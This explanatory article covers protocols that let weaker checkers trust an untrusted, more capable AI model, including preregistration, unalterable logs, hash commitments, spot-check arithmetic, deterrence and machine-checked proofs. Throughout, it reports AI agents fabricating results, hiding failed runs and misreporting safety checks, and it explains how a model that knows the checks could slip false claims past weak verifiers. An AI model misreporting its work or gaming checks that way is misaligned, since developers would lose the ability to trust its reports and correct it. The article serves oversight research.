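# Rules That Let a Weaker Checker Rely on an Untrusted, More Capable AI Model

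## The problem of using work from a model that may lie

A rule-based protocol is a fixed set of requirements on how an AI model produces and reports its work. Whoever receives the work rejects anything that breaks a requirement, however convincing it looks. Most of the requirements are familiar from ordinary science, such as stating the hypothesis and the analysis before seeing results, recording every run in a log the author cannot alter, and giving consistent answers. A person, or a smaller and better understood model, may be unable to judge whether a very capable model's finding is true but still able to judge whether the capable model followed the rules. Good rules should make it hard for a false finding to be accepted.

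The more capable model in this arrangement is untrusted, meaning that nobody has established its honesty and it may gain from a false statement. A trusted model is one for which there is good evidence that it will not deliberately mislead its users. The checker, which can be a person, a program or a weaker trusted model, decides whether to accept the untrusted model's output. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the untrusted model and the checker, and it could become wide. *Training AI to do alignment research* describes an imagined AI agent that corrects a human researcher point by point, with twenty more items still on its list, and that is "far more qualified to do my job than I am". Bridging means relying on an untrusted model's output because a weaker trusted checker has confirmed that the model kept the rules.

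A model is "untrusted" until someone has good reason to trust it, so even a perfectly honest model can be untrusted. Trust also comes in degrees. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a spectrum from treating a model as a worst-case adversary to deferring to it on everything, and suggests that developers could defer to a model on some tasks without trusting it on others.

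The problem is already practical because AI agents (language models that run code and use other tools over many steps) now carry out whole research projects. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that researchers at the university and at US national laboratories found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-written papers. Only three of the nine agents produced a submission that passed the integrity review. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that most of the failures involved agents claiming work they had not done, or numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. These findings do not establish that the agents meant to deceive anyone, but a model whose training rewarded finished tasks has something to gain from appearing to finish. A model with aims of its own might gain much more, for instance by getting its developer to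 adopt a safety method that does not work.

### Mistakes, carelessness and lies

A false report can come from an honest error, where the model had reasonable grounds for what it wrote, from carelessness, where it never looked, or from lying, where it stated what it judged to be false. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that judges that a required safety check failed but reports that it passed. An agent that misread the log would write the same sentence in good faith. If the first agent was mistaken and the check had passed, its report would be true but still a lie, so accuracy alone does not establish honesty.

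Lies, carelessness and honest mistakes are often impossible to tell apart from outside. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) describes logs in which an AI research agent's code fails, and the agent generates placeholder data and reports results as if the analysis had worked. It is hard to say whether this is deceit or a sloppy habit of producing whatever output is expected, and the question may not be well posed. *Truthful AI* (2021), an early proposal for standards of AI truthfulness, points out that legal penalties and social censure for lying often depend on an intention to deceive, and that nobody quite knows how to apply this to AI. A protocol can avoid the question by requiring every reported number to trace back to a logged run on the real data. Placeholder data then fails regardless of why the agent produced it, so a rule strict enough to stop lies will often stop carelessness and mistakes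 as well.

A check that catches innocent mistakes may not catch deliberate ones. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, observes that a manager's review of a programmer's work may be good enough to catch innocent bugs and still miss the ones the programmer is trying to hide. A saboteur puts bugs where the review is weakest, whereas innocent bugs occur more or less regardless of how the code is reviewed. In the case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and each time the lead agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, found the problem. This is encouraging evidence that a lead agent can catch sloppy work, but much weaker evidence that it could catch a subordinate that knew how it checked and wanted to get something past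 it.

Some honest errors also get past rules designed to catch lies. If a test of deception actually measures politeness, a model that uses it can follow every rule and still reach a false conclusion. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) studied AI scientists that defended general explanations their own data contradicted, and proposed two checks that take little work. Together the checks flagged all seven episodes, but they were designed from those same episodes, so this result is not a detection rate. Either check can rule out a wrong explanation but can't confirm a right one, because a wrong explanation will still pass if its predictions are correct in every case anyone has tested.

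### Why checking can be easier than producing

The approach depends on some tasks being harder to do than to check. Finding the two factors of 1,022,117 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 169 divisions. Confirming that they are 1,009 and 1,013 takes one multiplication, and it makes no difference who supplied them or why. A small program can likewise check each step of a formal proof that its operators could never have found.

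Research is more mixed, and Carlsmith sorts it by how people evaluate it. In some areas, the main question is whether a well-defined number improved. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, which includes physics, biology and mathematics, the questions are fuzzier, but experiments and formal methods keep correcting opinion. In conceptual work, such as philosophy or forecasting the far future, evaluators mostly have to rely on thinking the question through, and people have a poor record of reaching agreement. Breaking a hard judgment into small pieces does not always make it manageable for a weaker checker. Carlsmith doubts, for example, that a giant team of average online crowdworkers could evaluate a new piece of string theory that way.

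Even a result stated as a precise number can be hard to check. In the factoring example, the checker can simply multiply the factors. But a table of experimental results looks the same whether or not anyone ran the experiment, and the obvious way to find out is to repeat the whole experiment. Claims of absence, such as "the method has no harmful side effects", are even harder to check because they may require a wider search than the model made in the first place.

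Rules help by changing what the checker has to judge. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output (reading a textbook) from evaluating the process behind it (asking whether its authors are competent and honest). With an untrusted model, the process is the weak point, since nobody can vouch for the model's motives. If the rules require the model to submit a plan written in advance and a complete log, part of the process becomes output that a weaker checker can inspect. *VerifiedLab* (2026) provides some evidence that written rules also make checkers better, since they brought AI verifiers into agreement with expert decisions.

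A good protocol needs both soundness and completeness. Soundness means that the checker rejects a false claim with high probability, however the model behaves. Completeness means that an honest model with a true claim can get it accepted. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is perfectly sound and one that accepts everything is perfectly complete. Because soundness must hold however the model behaves, it can't be estimated from the average behaviour of models that were not trying to cheat. A sound protocol also has to account for the number of attempts. If a false claim has an independent 5% chance of being accepted each time it is submitted, a model that can submit it twenty times gets it accepted at least once with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

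### Hashes and commitments

Several of the rules need a way to record a text at a given time so that later changes can be detected, sometimes without revealing the text. A cryptographic hash is a function that turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. Under the widely used function SHA-256, "hello" gives a string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. A commitment is a sealed record that uses this property, usually a hash with a timestamp from someone other than the author. For example, a model gives the checker the hash of its analysis plan on Monday, runs the experiment on Tuesday and shows the plan on Wednesday. The checker then hashes the plan and compares the two strings, which will differ if even one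 character has changed. If the text is easy to guess, such as "the rate will fall to 24%", the author appends a random string before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could hash every percentage and see which one matches. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) contains a real example. Its decision rules were recorded under the abbreviated hash da8c140 at 01:35:01 UTC on 9 July 2026, the run began 18 seconds later, and the header of the run's log contains the same hash. A commitment shows that the text existed by the recorded time and has not changed since, but it doesn't show that the text is true or that the author hadn't already run the experiment in secret.

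### A running example

Suppose a developer asks an untrusted model for a training method that makes a small model less deceptive. An answer counts as deceptive if it contradicts the small model's internal knowledge. The untrusted model reports that, on a 500-question test, training reduced the number of deceptive answers from 150 to 120, or from 30% to 24%. The developer must decide whether to believe this report, with only a weaker trusted model to help check it.

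The case is close to current practice. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, and used a separate program to score the results. This is a favourable case because there is a score to check, but the score can still mislead in at least five ways.

The model may report an experiment that it never ran. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gives the example of an agent that claims a download succeeded when it has fabricated the entire file, and experimental figures are no harder to make up. The remedy is a recorded experiment, whose code, inputs, runs and outputs go into a log that the model cannot alter. The speaker in *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade*, a talk about the work of an AI research group, describes recording every call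 to a language model with an independent provider, so that nobody can later claim the model wrote something it did not. The checker can go further by rerunning all or part of the computation (re-execution) or by asking for an attestation, a signed statement, often from special hardware, that a given program ran on given inputs. Simple arithmetic can also provide a small consistency check, a test of whether several statements can all be true together. For example, a reported deception rate of 24.3% on 500 questions would mean 121.5 deceptive answers, so at least one of the figures would have to be wrong.

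The model may also report a real run that is the best of many. The computer scientist Nihar Shah, whose findings appear in NDTV's *New study claims AI agents may be skilled researchers*, caught research agents running an experiment several times and reporting only the best outcome. Suppose the method does nothing, the small model's true rate stays at 30%, and the untrusted model tests the small model afresh before and after each attempt. If the answers are independent, a drop of six points or more appears in about one attempt in fifty. After twenty attempts, the chance of at least one such drop is about one in three. Preregistration addresses this selective reporting by having the model commit to its hypothesis, method and analysis before seeing results. It must come with a full log of runs, because the model could otherwise preregister twenty times and mention one. The problem can arise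 without bad faith. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents' top score is too high because it is the best of roughly 150.

The third possibility is that the grading changed between rounds. If the grader counted evasive answers as deceptive in the first round but not in the second, and 30 of the 150 deceptive answers were merely evasive, the whole improvement would appear without any change in the small model. Preregistration covers this too, if it includes the grading code and the same code scores both rounds. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities, calls for evaluators to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion and whether they had credibly registered this beforehand.

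Test questions may also have leaked into the training data, in which case the small model has memorized 500 answers and learned little about honesty. The useful rules here limit access to test data. Chen and colleagues never showed their agents the test examples, used the operating system to block all access to one further test, and had a monitoring model read the training code and reject any method that used evaluation data.

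A report can omit a harm even if every figure in it is correct. For example, a small model will deceive less often if it has lost the ability to answer hard questions or refuses most of them. To guard against such omissions, a rule requires the untrusted model to report a fixed list of other measurements, whether or not they look good. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly lowered performance on any of three tests of general ability, whatever its safety score. Some ideas contributed by human researchers in the same study failed that requirement.

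### Where the idea comes from

No single early text seems to combine preregistration, recorded experiments and consistency checks into a scheme for relying on an untrusted model, but the scheme draws on several older practices. Scientists adopted preregistration because they worried about their own habits. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) now proposes it for AI safety work, along with mandatory reporting of null results and at least one independent attempt to break any major safety claim. Among people these commitments are mostly voluntary, and *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments are hard to sustain. It describes software that enforces them by preventing researchers from seeing any estimates before they choose the question. Auditing supplies the principle that the party under examination should not control the records.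 *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) extends record-keeping to AI research by calling for workflows that document themselves as they run.

Soundness and completeness, as used here, come from interactive proofs, a branch of theoretical computer science dating from the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it has no reason to trust. *Prover-verifier games improve* (2024) applied this setup to language models by training strong models to write solutions that small ones could check.

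*Truthful AI* suggested that checking whether AI systems meet high standards of truthfulness might take much less effort than checking whether people do. Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) proposed that each answer come with a long justification, ideally one that a reader could check at every step. It noted that the model's reasons for writing the justification would matter less if the justification were solid enough. Later that year, Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* called for openness about how AI systems reach their research results, and for independent evaluators who test whether a system tells different audiences contradictory things.

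Tor Økland Barstad, who writes about AI alignment online, probably came closest to an early statement of the combined idea. In *Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions*, Barstad compares the task to magicians setting rules for other magicians, such as "no cards allowed". The rules should restrict arguments to forms in which humans are hard to fool, and they fail if anyone can still produce high-scoring arguments for contradictory conclusions. Barstad's *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* comes close to bridging. It proposes getting an untrusted AI to produce programs that humans can verify, then using those programs to widen the range of what humans can verify.

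## What makes a rule easy to check

A rule is easy to check if someone who could not have done the work can still tell whether the model followed it. "Use sound statistics" is hard to check because deciding what is sound may take as much skill as the research itself. "Grade both rounds with the program whose hash you submitted on Monday" is easier, since the checker only has to hash the program, rerun it, and compare the hash and grades with those the model submitted. Some questions will always need judgment, but a good protocol reserves it for those that can't be settled by counting, matching or recomputing.

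Bright-line rules like these can disqualify an honest and correct study over a late timestamp, and a dull study of an unimportant question can satisfy all of them. Following the rules is therefore weak evidence that research is good. It only excludes particular ways the research could be false.

The rules also have to cover how the model worked, because a finished paper may not show how it was produced. The AI Scientist, a version of which was among the research agents Nihar Shah tested, was the first AI system to get an original research paper through peer review (Library Learning Space, 2026). Reviewers normally see the paper but not the discarded runs behind it, so passing peer review is little evidence of what happened in those runs.

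Sometimes the checker can't tell whether a claim is true. *Truthful AI* describes the dilemma this creates when a system understands a topic better than its evaluators do. Penalising claims the evaluators can't verify deprives users of the system's better understanding, but assuming those claims are correct lets the system lie freely. A rule-based protocol accepts the loss to users and rejects claims by default. The model must supply the evidence, so a missing log counts against a claim just as a contradictory log would. Otherwise, a model trying to hide something would do best by submitting as little as possible.

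The most demanding version of this principle requires a justification that a reader can check at every step, which Forethought calls ideal but perhaps infeasible. Each step would name the earlier steps it relies on, so the checker would only have to decide whether it follows from them, without needing to understand the whole argument. One difficulty is that most arguments outside mathematics have steps that are only likely to hold. If each of 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of holding, there is only about a 37% chance that they all hold, even though each step looks fine on its own.

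### Negligent falsehoods

*Truthful AI* looks for a clear rule that could apply to anything an AI system states. A rule against saying what the system doesn't believe would be hard to check, because evaluators would have to find out what it believes. A developer could escape such a rule by building a system that nobody can interpret. Training could also lead a system to believe a useful falsehood, which it could then state without breaking the rule. A rule against harmful falsehoods would require evaluators to trace a statement's effects through a long chain of later events.

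The proposal therefore targets negligent falsehoods, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Evaluators make two judgments. They first decide how likely the statement is to be false, using everything now known, including facts that emerged later. They then decide whether an AI system could have recognised the problem at the time, with the information it had or should have had. For this second judgment, they compare the statement with what other AI systems would have said and ignore the particular system's ability, because otherwise developers could gain by deploying systems that seemed weak.

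In one version, both the evaluators and a panel of benchmark AI systems score each statement's accuracy from 0 to 1. A statement is negligent if both scores fall below a threshold, such as 0.3. Suppose the untrusted model in the running example writes that its training method "made the small model honest", although the log still contains 120 deceptive answers out of 500. The evaluators might score this 0.1 and the benchmark systems 0.2, which would make it negligent. Now suppose the model reports that its method reduced the share of deceptive answers to 24%, but the drop came from a fault in the test that nobody could have noticed. That report would be false but not negligent, because the benchmark systems would have scored it highly.

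The main attraction of defining negligent falsehoods by comparison with other systems is that nobody has to establish a motive. But the comparison works badly when a model is far more capable than the benchmark systems. Such a model could tell falsehoods that only it could recognise, and the definition would not count them as negligent.

Another argument against enforcing the standard is that it could leave people more misled. The standard deliberately covers only what a statement claims, not how a listener reacts to it, so a model with a reason to mislead can switch to true statements from which readers will predictably draw a false conclusion. For example, if a model known for its expertise writes that it has "no idea" whether a method is safe, many readers will conclude that the question is much harder than it is. Readers who know that someone punishes false statements may also become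 less wary, whereas people who encounter crude lies at least learn to be careful.

This objection seems right when the standard is used alone. *Truthful AI* proposes a partial remedy called truthfulness amplification, in which the user asks follow-up questions and the answers must meet the same standard. For example, the user might ask whether a day of independent research would significantly change their mind. In ordinary conversation, this depends on the user thinking to ask. A research protocol can require the same questions every time, so the objection has less force there, although a fixed list will still have gaps.

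Who applies the standard matters too. Forethought thinks a law against blatant falsehoods by AI systems might be good if courts applied it reasonably and set a high threshold, but very bad if it were used to push political agendas.

### How well the best rule can do

Even an ideal rule leads to mistakes if the checker can examine only a little of the evidence. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) works out how many mistakes are unavoidable in a simple economic model. A speaker knows several facts and wants a listener to accept a request. The listener should accept only if the facts justify it, but can verify just one of them. The speaker and listener are in much the same position as an untrusted model and its checker. The listener first fixes a rule for what to verify after each thing the speaker might say and when to accept. The speaker then says whatever gives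 the best chance of acceptance. The best rule leads to the fewest wrong decisions, where rejecting a good request counts the same as accepting a bad one.

In one of the paper's examples, there are two facts, each a whole number from 1 to 5, and all 25 combinations are equally likely. The listener should accept if the numbers add up to at least 7, which is true of 10 combinations, so rejecting everything would be wrong 10 times out of 25. If the listener ignored the speaker, verified the first number and accepted if it was 4 or 5, it would be wrong 6 times. The best possible rule is to accept only if the speaker can show a 5. This rule is wrong 5 times out of 25, or 20% of the time, because it rejects (3,4), (4,3) and (4,4) when it should accept them, and accepts (1,5) and (5,1) when it should reject them.

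No rule does better, because every rule makes at least one mistake among the combinations (4,4), (4,2) and (2,4), of which only (4,4) deserves acceptance. Suppose a speaker with (4,4) makes the best case for it. Rejecting that case is a mistake. If the listener accepts it after verifying the first number, a speaker with (4,2) could have passed by saying the same thing. If the listener accepts it after verifying the second number, a speaker with (2,4) could have passed the same way. If the rule involves chance, the probabilities of a mistake on the three combinations add up to at least one. The 25 combinations contain five such trios that don't overlap, so every rule makes at least five mistakes.

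Choosing at random what to verify sometimes reduces errors. Another of the paper's examples has three facts, which could be whether each of three runs of an experiment succeeded, with success and failure equally likely. The listener should accept the claim if at least two runs succeeded. The speaker names two runs as successes, and the listener tosses a coin to decide which one to verify. A speaker with at least two successes always passes, and a speaker with only one passes half the time. Exactly one run succeeds in three of the eight possible cases, so the rule errs in an average of 1.5 cases out of 8, or about 19%. The best rule without a coin errs in 2 out of 8, or 25%. In the example with numbers from 1 to 5, however, hearing both numbers and verifying one at random would give seven mistakes instead of five.

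With two facts, the listener always has a rule that errs at most one third of the time. If a share δ of requests deserves acceptance, rejecting everything errs with probability δ, and verifying one of the two claimed facts at random errs with probability at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of these is never more than one third. The lowest achievable error rate can be exactly one third, for instance when each fact has three equally likely values and the listener should accept only if the two match. Rejecting everything is then as good as any other rule, because one value alone gives no information about whether they match. A rule that requires two records to agree is similarly useless to a checker who can open only one.

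### Spot checks

Real logs contain many more than two facts, and a checker can usually verify more than one. If a share *f* of the records is false, *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. With 5% of records false and 60 checks, this is about 95%, whether the log has ten thousand records or a million. But if the lie depends on one false record among 1,000, 60 checks will find it only 6% of the time. The checker would have to examine 950 records to find it with 95% probability.

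Good rules therefore ensure that a lie leaves many traces. If the untrusted model in the running example had to report only two totals, it could claim the improvement by changing one number. Suppose instead that it must submit all 500 answers from the second round, each with its grade, and that the small model really gave 150 deceptive answers. To claim 120, the untrusted model must falsify 30 of the 500 records (6%). Regrading 60 records at random would then have about a 98% chance of finding at least one false record.

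Long arguments are harder to check by sampling. Forethought hopes that people could become more sceptical of unsupported AI statements while still believing those backed by an argument that someone has broken into parts and spot-checked. Spot checks can work well when the parts are separate pieces of evidence for the same conclusion. But in a chain of 1,000 steps, one false step is enough to invalidate the conclusion, and 60 checks will usually miss it. Some interactive proofs avoid this problem by making the prover encode its argument so that a single false step causes errors in much of the encoding. Otherwise, somebody has to check every step.

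The formula also assumes that the model hands over its records before it can learn which ones the checker will pick, and that the checker recognises a false record on seeing it. If the checker recognises only half of the false records it examines, the 95% in the first example falls to 78%. A rule that rejects the whole study at the first error would also reject a lot of honest work, because if 1% of an honest model's records contain a slip, 60 checks will find at least one about 45% of the time. A better rule might allow a few slips but have the checker look at whether they all favour the claim.

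Counting rare falsehoods takes a lot of work even when nobody is hiding them. *Truthful AI* notes that estimating a rate of one negligent falsehood per 1,000 inputs takes at least thousands of inputs, so evaluators would have to automate at least part of the work. If the automated questioner behaves differently from real users, the system might be truthful during the test and lie afterwards.

### Deterrence

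In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, the only penalty for a speaker caught lying is that the request is rejected, so every speaker claims to deserve acceptance. A real developer may be able to impose a larger penalty. Let *d* be the chance of detecting a lie, *L* what the model loses if caught and *G* what it gains if not, both compared with telling the truth. Lying leaves the model worse off on average if *d*·*L* > (1 − *d*)·*G*. The loss has to be about 16 times the gain if the chance of detection is 6%, but only about a fiftieth of the gain if the chance is 98%.

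The condition assumes that the model weighs consequences, has a fairly accurate idea of *d*, and cares about whatever the developer can take away. All of this is uncertain. A developer can retrain a model or withdraw it from use, but a given model may not mind, and one that expects to be replaced next month has little to lose. The gain from a single accepted lie could be very large, for instance if it led the developer to use a flawed safety method on every later model. Threats won't affect an agent that fabricates results out of habit, because it isn't weighing consequences, although retraining it on the cases that checkers catch might change its behavior.

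To deter a falsehood, the penalty also has to reflect how much the model could gain from it. *Truthful AI* suggests that sanctions should rise sharply with a falsehood's severity, meaning roughly how obvious it would be to someone well informed. That makes sense as a standard of conduct but could be a poor deterrent, because an inconspicuous falsehood, such as a slightly wrong figure in a safety report, might benefit the model far more than a blatant one.

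Relying on deterrence therefore requires knowing something about the model's aims, and nobody has established what an untrusted model's aims are. The spot-check formula doesn't require this knowledge, so it seems wise to choose the number of checks as if deterrence didn't work and to treat any deterrent effect as a bonus.

### When a cheap check should call an expensive one

The best ways of checking a record are usually too expensive to use every time. *Truthful AI* suggests tiers of checks, starting with cheap public software that anyone could run on a mildly suspicious statement and ending with an exhaustive investigation. Because few cases would reach the top tier, each could get a panel of experts or a jury with enough time to learn the subject. The lower tiers would be designed to predict what the top tier would decide.

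In the ICML paper *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) worked out when to refer an answer from a weak verifier to a strong one. The weak verifier gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, and the strong verifier's verdict is treated as correct. The system can accept an answer, reject it, or pay for the strong verifier to check it. They first assume that the weak verifier is calibrated, meaning that 80% of the answers scoring 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other score. Some optimal policy then has two thresholds. The system rejects answers below the lower one, accepts answers above the upper one, and sends the rest to the strong verifier.

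The thresholds depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose accepting a wrong answer is as bad as running 20 strong checks, and rejecting a right one is as bad as running four. Accepting an answer with score *w* then has an expected loss of 20(1 − *w*), rejecting it has an expected loss of 4*w*, and a strong check has a loss of 1. Accepting has the lowest expected loss above 0.95, rejecting does below 0.25, and the strong check does in between. Calibration alone doesn't make the weak verifier useful. If half of all answers are correct, a verifier that scores every answer 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but every answer still needs a strong check.

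Assuming calibration is risky with an untrusted model, because a model with information about how the weak verifier works may produce false answers that score 0.99. The paper's practical algorithm drops this assumption and adjusts both thresholds as verdicts from the strong verifier come in. It also sends a small random share of cases to the strong verifier even when the score looks decisive. Without these random checks, if the weak verifier started giving high scores to wrong answers, the system would accept them all without detecting the problem.

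The algorithm limits the share of wrong answers that the system accepts and the share of right answers that it rejects, whatever the source of the answers. In a test on Sudoku, a language model proposed one digit at a time. When the strong verifier checked every digit, the system solved 44.2% of puzzles with an average of 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. With the algorithm, it solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks, and with the weak verifier alone, it solved 33.6%. On the hardest mathematics problems in the study, the weak scores were less decisive, so the algorithm reduced strong checks by less. It reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 when the strong verifier was used every time.

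The guarantee is loose because it includes a margin that shrinks only as cases accumulate. If the system randomly rechecks a tenth of its confident decisions, the margin at 95% confidence is still more than 30 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers, and reducing it to about three points takes 100,000. In the paper's experiments, the error rates settled near their targets, so the formula probably overstates the margin for models that aren't trying to beat it.

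Kiyani and colleagues guarantee error rates only on average over all cases, which is a more serious limitation for an untrusted model. If the system accepts 1% of wrong answers, that 1% could be the answers that matter most. A developer could reduce this risk by sending every high-stakes claim straight to the strong check, but for work far beyond human ability, a strong check may not exist.

### Machine-checked proof

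In formal mathematics, the check is both easy to run and strong. Lean is a proof checker, a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and confirms that each step follows from the ones before. Such a proof is the kind of justification Forethought had in mind. Because Lean checks every step, the weaker checker does not need sampling or deterrence.

In November 2026, an AI research system from the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI), running a non-public Anthropic model, proved a central conjecture about quantum computing and supplied a complete Lean version of the proof (PSI, *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, 2026). In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) recalls writing in 2019 about an earlier attempt that proved fallacious. Experts reading sympathetically can miss a fallacy of that sort, but Lean would reject the proof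 at the faulty step, whoever wrote it.

Length also stops being an obstacle. Aaronson also reports, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without sleep.

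The checker must still confirm that the formal statement matches what people meant, because Lean's conventions can be surprising. For example, its ordinary counting numbers have no negatives, so for them 3 − 5 equals 0 and 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5. A theorem that uses subtraction carelessly may have a valid proof but differ from the one its readers have in mind. The checker has to read the theorem and every definition it depends on, and make sure the proof uses no extra assumptions. This takes expertise, but usually far less than finding or following the proof. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, mentions that the physicist Phiala Shanahan studied the Lean version of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof and that Jim Halverson gave the proof a further check.

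Readers can also easily take a correct statement to mean more than it does. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is, roughly, that if a low-degree polynomial in many yes-or-no variables takes values between 0 and 1 and varies a fair amount, then at least one variable has a substantial influence on its value. Combined with a separate theorem by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis, it implies that, for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs, a quantum computer can't manage with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary one. Aaronson had to explain to readers that this doesn't "kill quantum supremacy" or change how anyone builds quantum computers.

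Most claims a developer cares about have no formal statement to prove. Lean could confirm that 150 out of 500 is 30% and 120 out of 500 is 24%, but not that the small model gave those numbers of deceptive answers.

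## Preregistration: fixing the claim before the result is known

When only an experiment can settle a claim, preregistration requires the model to fix its plan before there is any data. A weaker checker can then test compliance mostly by comparing the report with the plan.

### The procedure

The untrusted model starts by writing a plan. In the running example, the plan would contain the code of the training method, the exact version of the small model, the 500 questions, the prompts and the grading program. It would also include a prediction of fewer deceptive answers after training than before, the statistical test, and the result that would count as success. The plan also has to specify details such as whether a refusal counts as deceptive, what happens if some answers are garbled, and how many times the test will run. A good plan is specific enough that two people with the same raw answers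 would calculate the same result.

The model then seals the plan, either by giving the checker its hash or by depositing it in an archive that records the time. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, used an archive for a study of whether AI coding assistants verify where software comes from. Shan deposited the plan on 22 August 2026, eight days before the first of 1,920 trials. Before the deposit, a program compared the written protocol with the configuration file and the code, and it would not have built the deposit if they had disagreed. This precaution is sensible because a plan that contradicts itself lets its author choose the more convenient version later.

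The run may start once the checker has the sealed plan. A timestamp can't prove that the model waited, so it helps if the checker controls something the run needs. For example, the checker could keep the 500 questions and release them only after receiving the hash.

Plans sometimes have to change for innocent reasons, so the model also keeps a deviations log. Each entry records what changed, when and why, and whether anyone had seen results by then. The one entry in Shan's log records the replacement of a registered model that had produced no usable action in any of four pilot trials. Shan replaced it before the registered trials began, which does little harm. It would do more harm if the untrusted model decided, after seeing the answers, that evasive replies no longer counted as deceptive. The checker could still treat the result as a suggestion for further work if that change was logged,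 but should reject it otherwise. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* includes a rule that a silent deviation voids the preregistration.

At the end, the checker hashes the plan, confirms that it predates the run, and compares it line by line with the report. Medicine has useful lists of discrepancies to look for. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes five ways a trial's reported main outcome can differ from the registered one. Researchers can demote the registered main outcome to a secondary one, omit it, introduce a new main outcome, promote a secondary outcome to main, or measure the same outcome at a different time.

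A definition can also change while its name stays the same. Prieto and colleagues cite a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding, in which the p-value (the chance of a result at least this strong if the treatment does nothing) ranged from below 0.001 to 0.89. Deception is at least as hard to define as bleeding, so preregistering only a description of the grading program would not be enough.

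### Twenty tries

Suppose the untrusted model tries 20 training methods, none of which has any effect, and reports only the best result. How surprising is a fall from 150 deceptive answers to 120?

For a single method, a standard comparison of two percentages gives the answer. Across both rounds, 270 of 1,000 answers were deceptive, or 27%. If training changes nothing, the difference between the rounds has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of √(0.27 × 0.73 × (1/500 + 1/500)), or about 2.8 percentage points. A drop of six points is 2.14 standard errors, and chance produces a drop at least that large about 1.6% of the time. If the 20 comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one of them shows such a drop is

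1 − (1 − 0.016)²⁰ ≈ 0.28, or 28%.

With 20 worthless methods, a result that has a 1.6% chance of occurring in one comparison would therefore turn up more than a quarter of the time. The earlier estimate of one in three assumed a true rate of 30% instead of 27%. The best of the 20 methods will show a drop of about five points on average, so a six-point drop is hardly remarkable. If the model compared all 20 methods with one shared first round, the comparisons would not be independent and the chance would be about 15%, still far above 1.6%.

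The simplest remedy is for the model to register one method and report the result whatever it is. It could instead register all 20 and accept a stricter standard. Dividing the usual 5% threshold by 20 gives 0.25%, and the small model would then have to give about 110 deceptive answers or fewer in the second round, so 120 would be too many. The most useful arrangement is probably to let the model try any methods, then register the winner and test it once more on new questions. If the winner had no real effect, it would repeat its six-point drop only 1.6% of the time. This requires another 1,000 answers but doesn't restrict the search.

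### Evidence from human research

Researchers can fool themselves within a single experiment, because it contains many small choices. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect and counted how often a researcher would find a p-value below 0.05. This happens 5% of the time when the researcher has no freedom in the analysis. The rate rose to 9.5% when the researcher could choose between two outcome measures and their average, 7.7% when they could add ten participants per group if the first result was not significant, 11.7% when they could adjust for gender, and 12.6% when they could drop one of three conditions. A researcher who used all four freedoms found a false effect 60.7% of the time.

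They also did this with real students and found that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people almost a year and a half younger than listening to another song did. They used legitimate statistics, and every number they reported was true. Simmons and colleagues proposed fuller disclosure as the remedy, but acknowledged that it would not help against wilful deception, which they considered unusual. Nobody can assume that wilful deception is unusual in an untrusted model.

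*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large cardiovascular trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. All the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered their main outcome before publication. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If their investigators had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, the later trials might have had a success rate similar to that of the earlier ones.

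Other changes around 2000, besides registration, could also explain the drop. Ordinary heart care improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an added benefit, and the institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin found about the same use of placebos in both periods, which rules out one rival explanation, but they do not claim that registration caused the drop.

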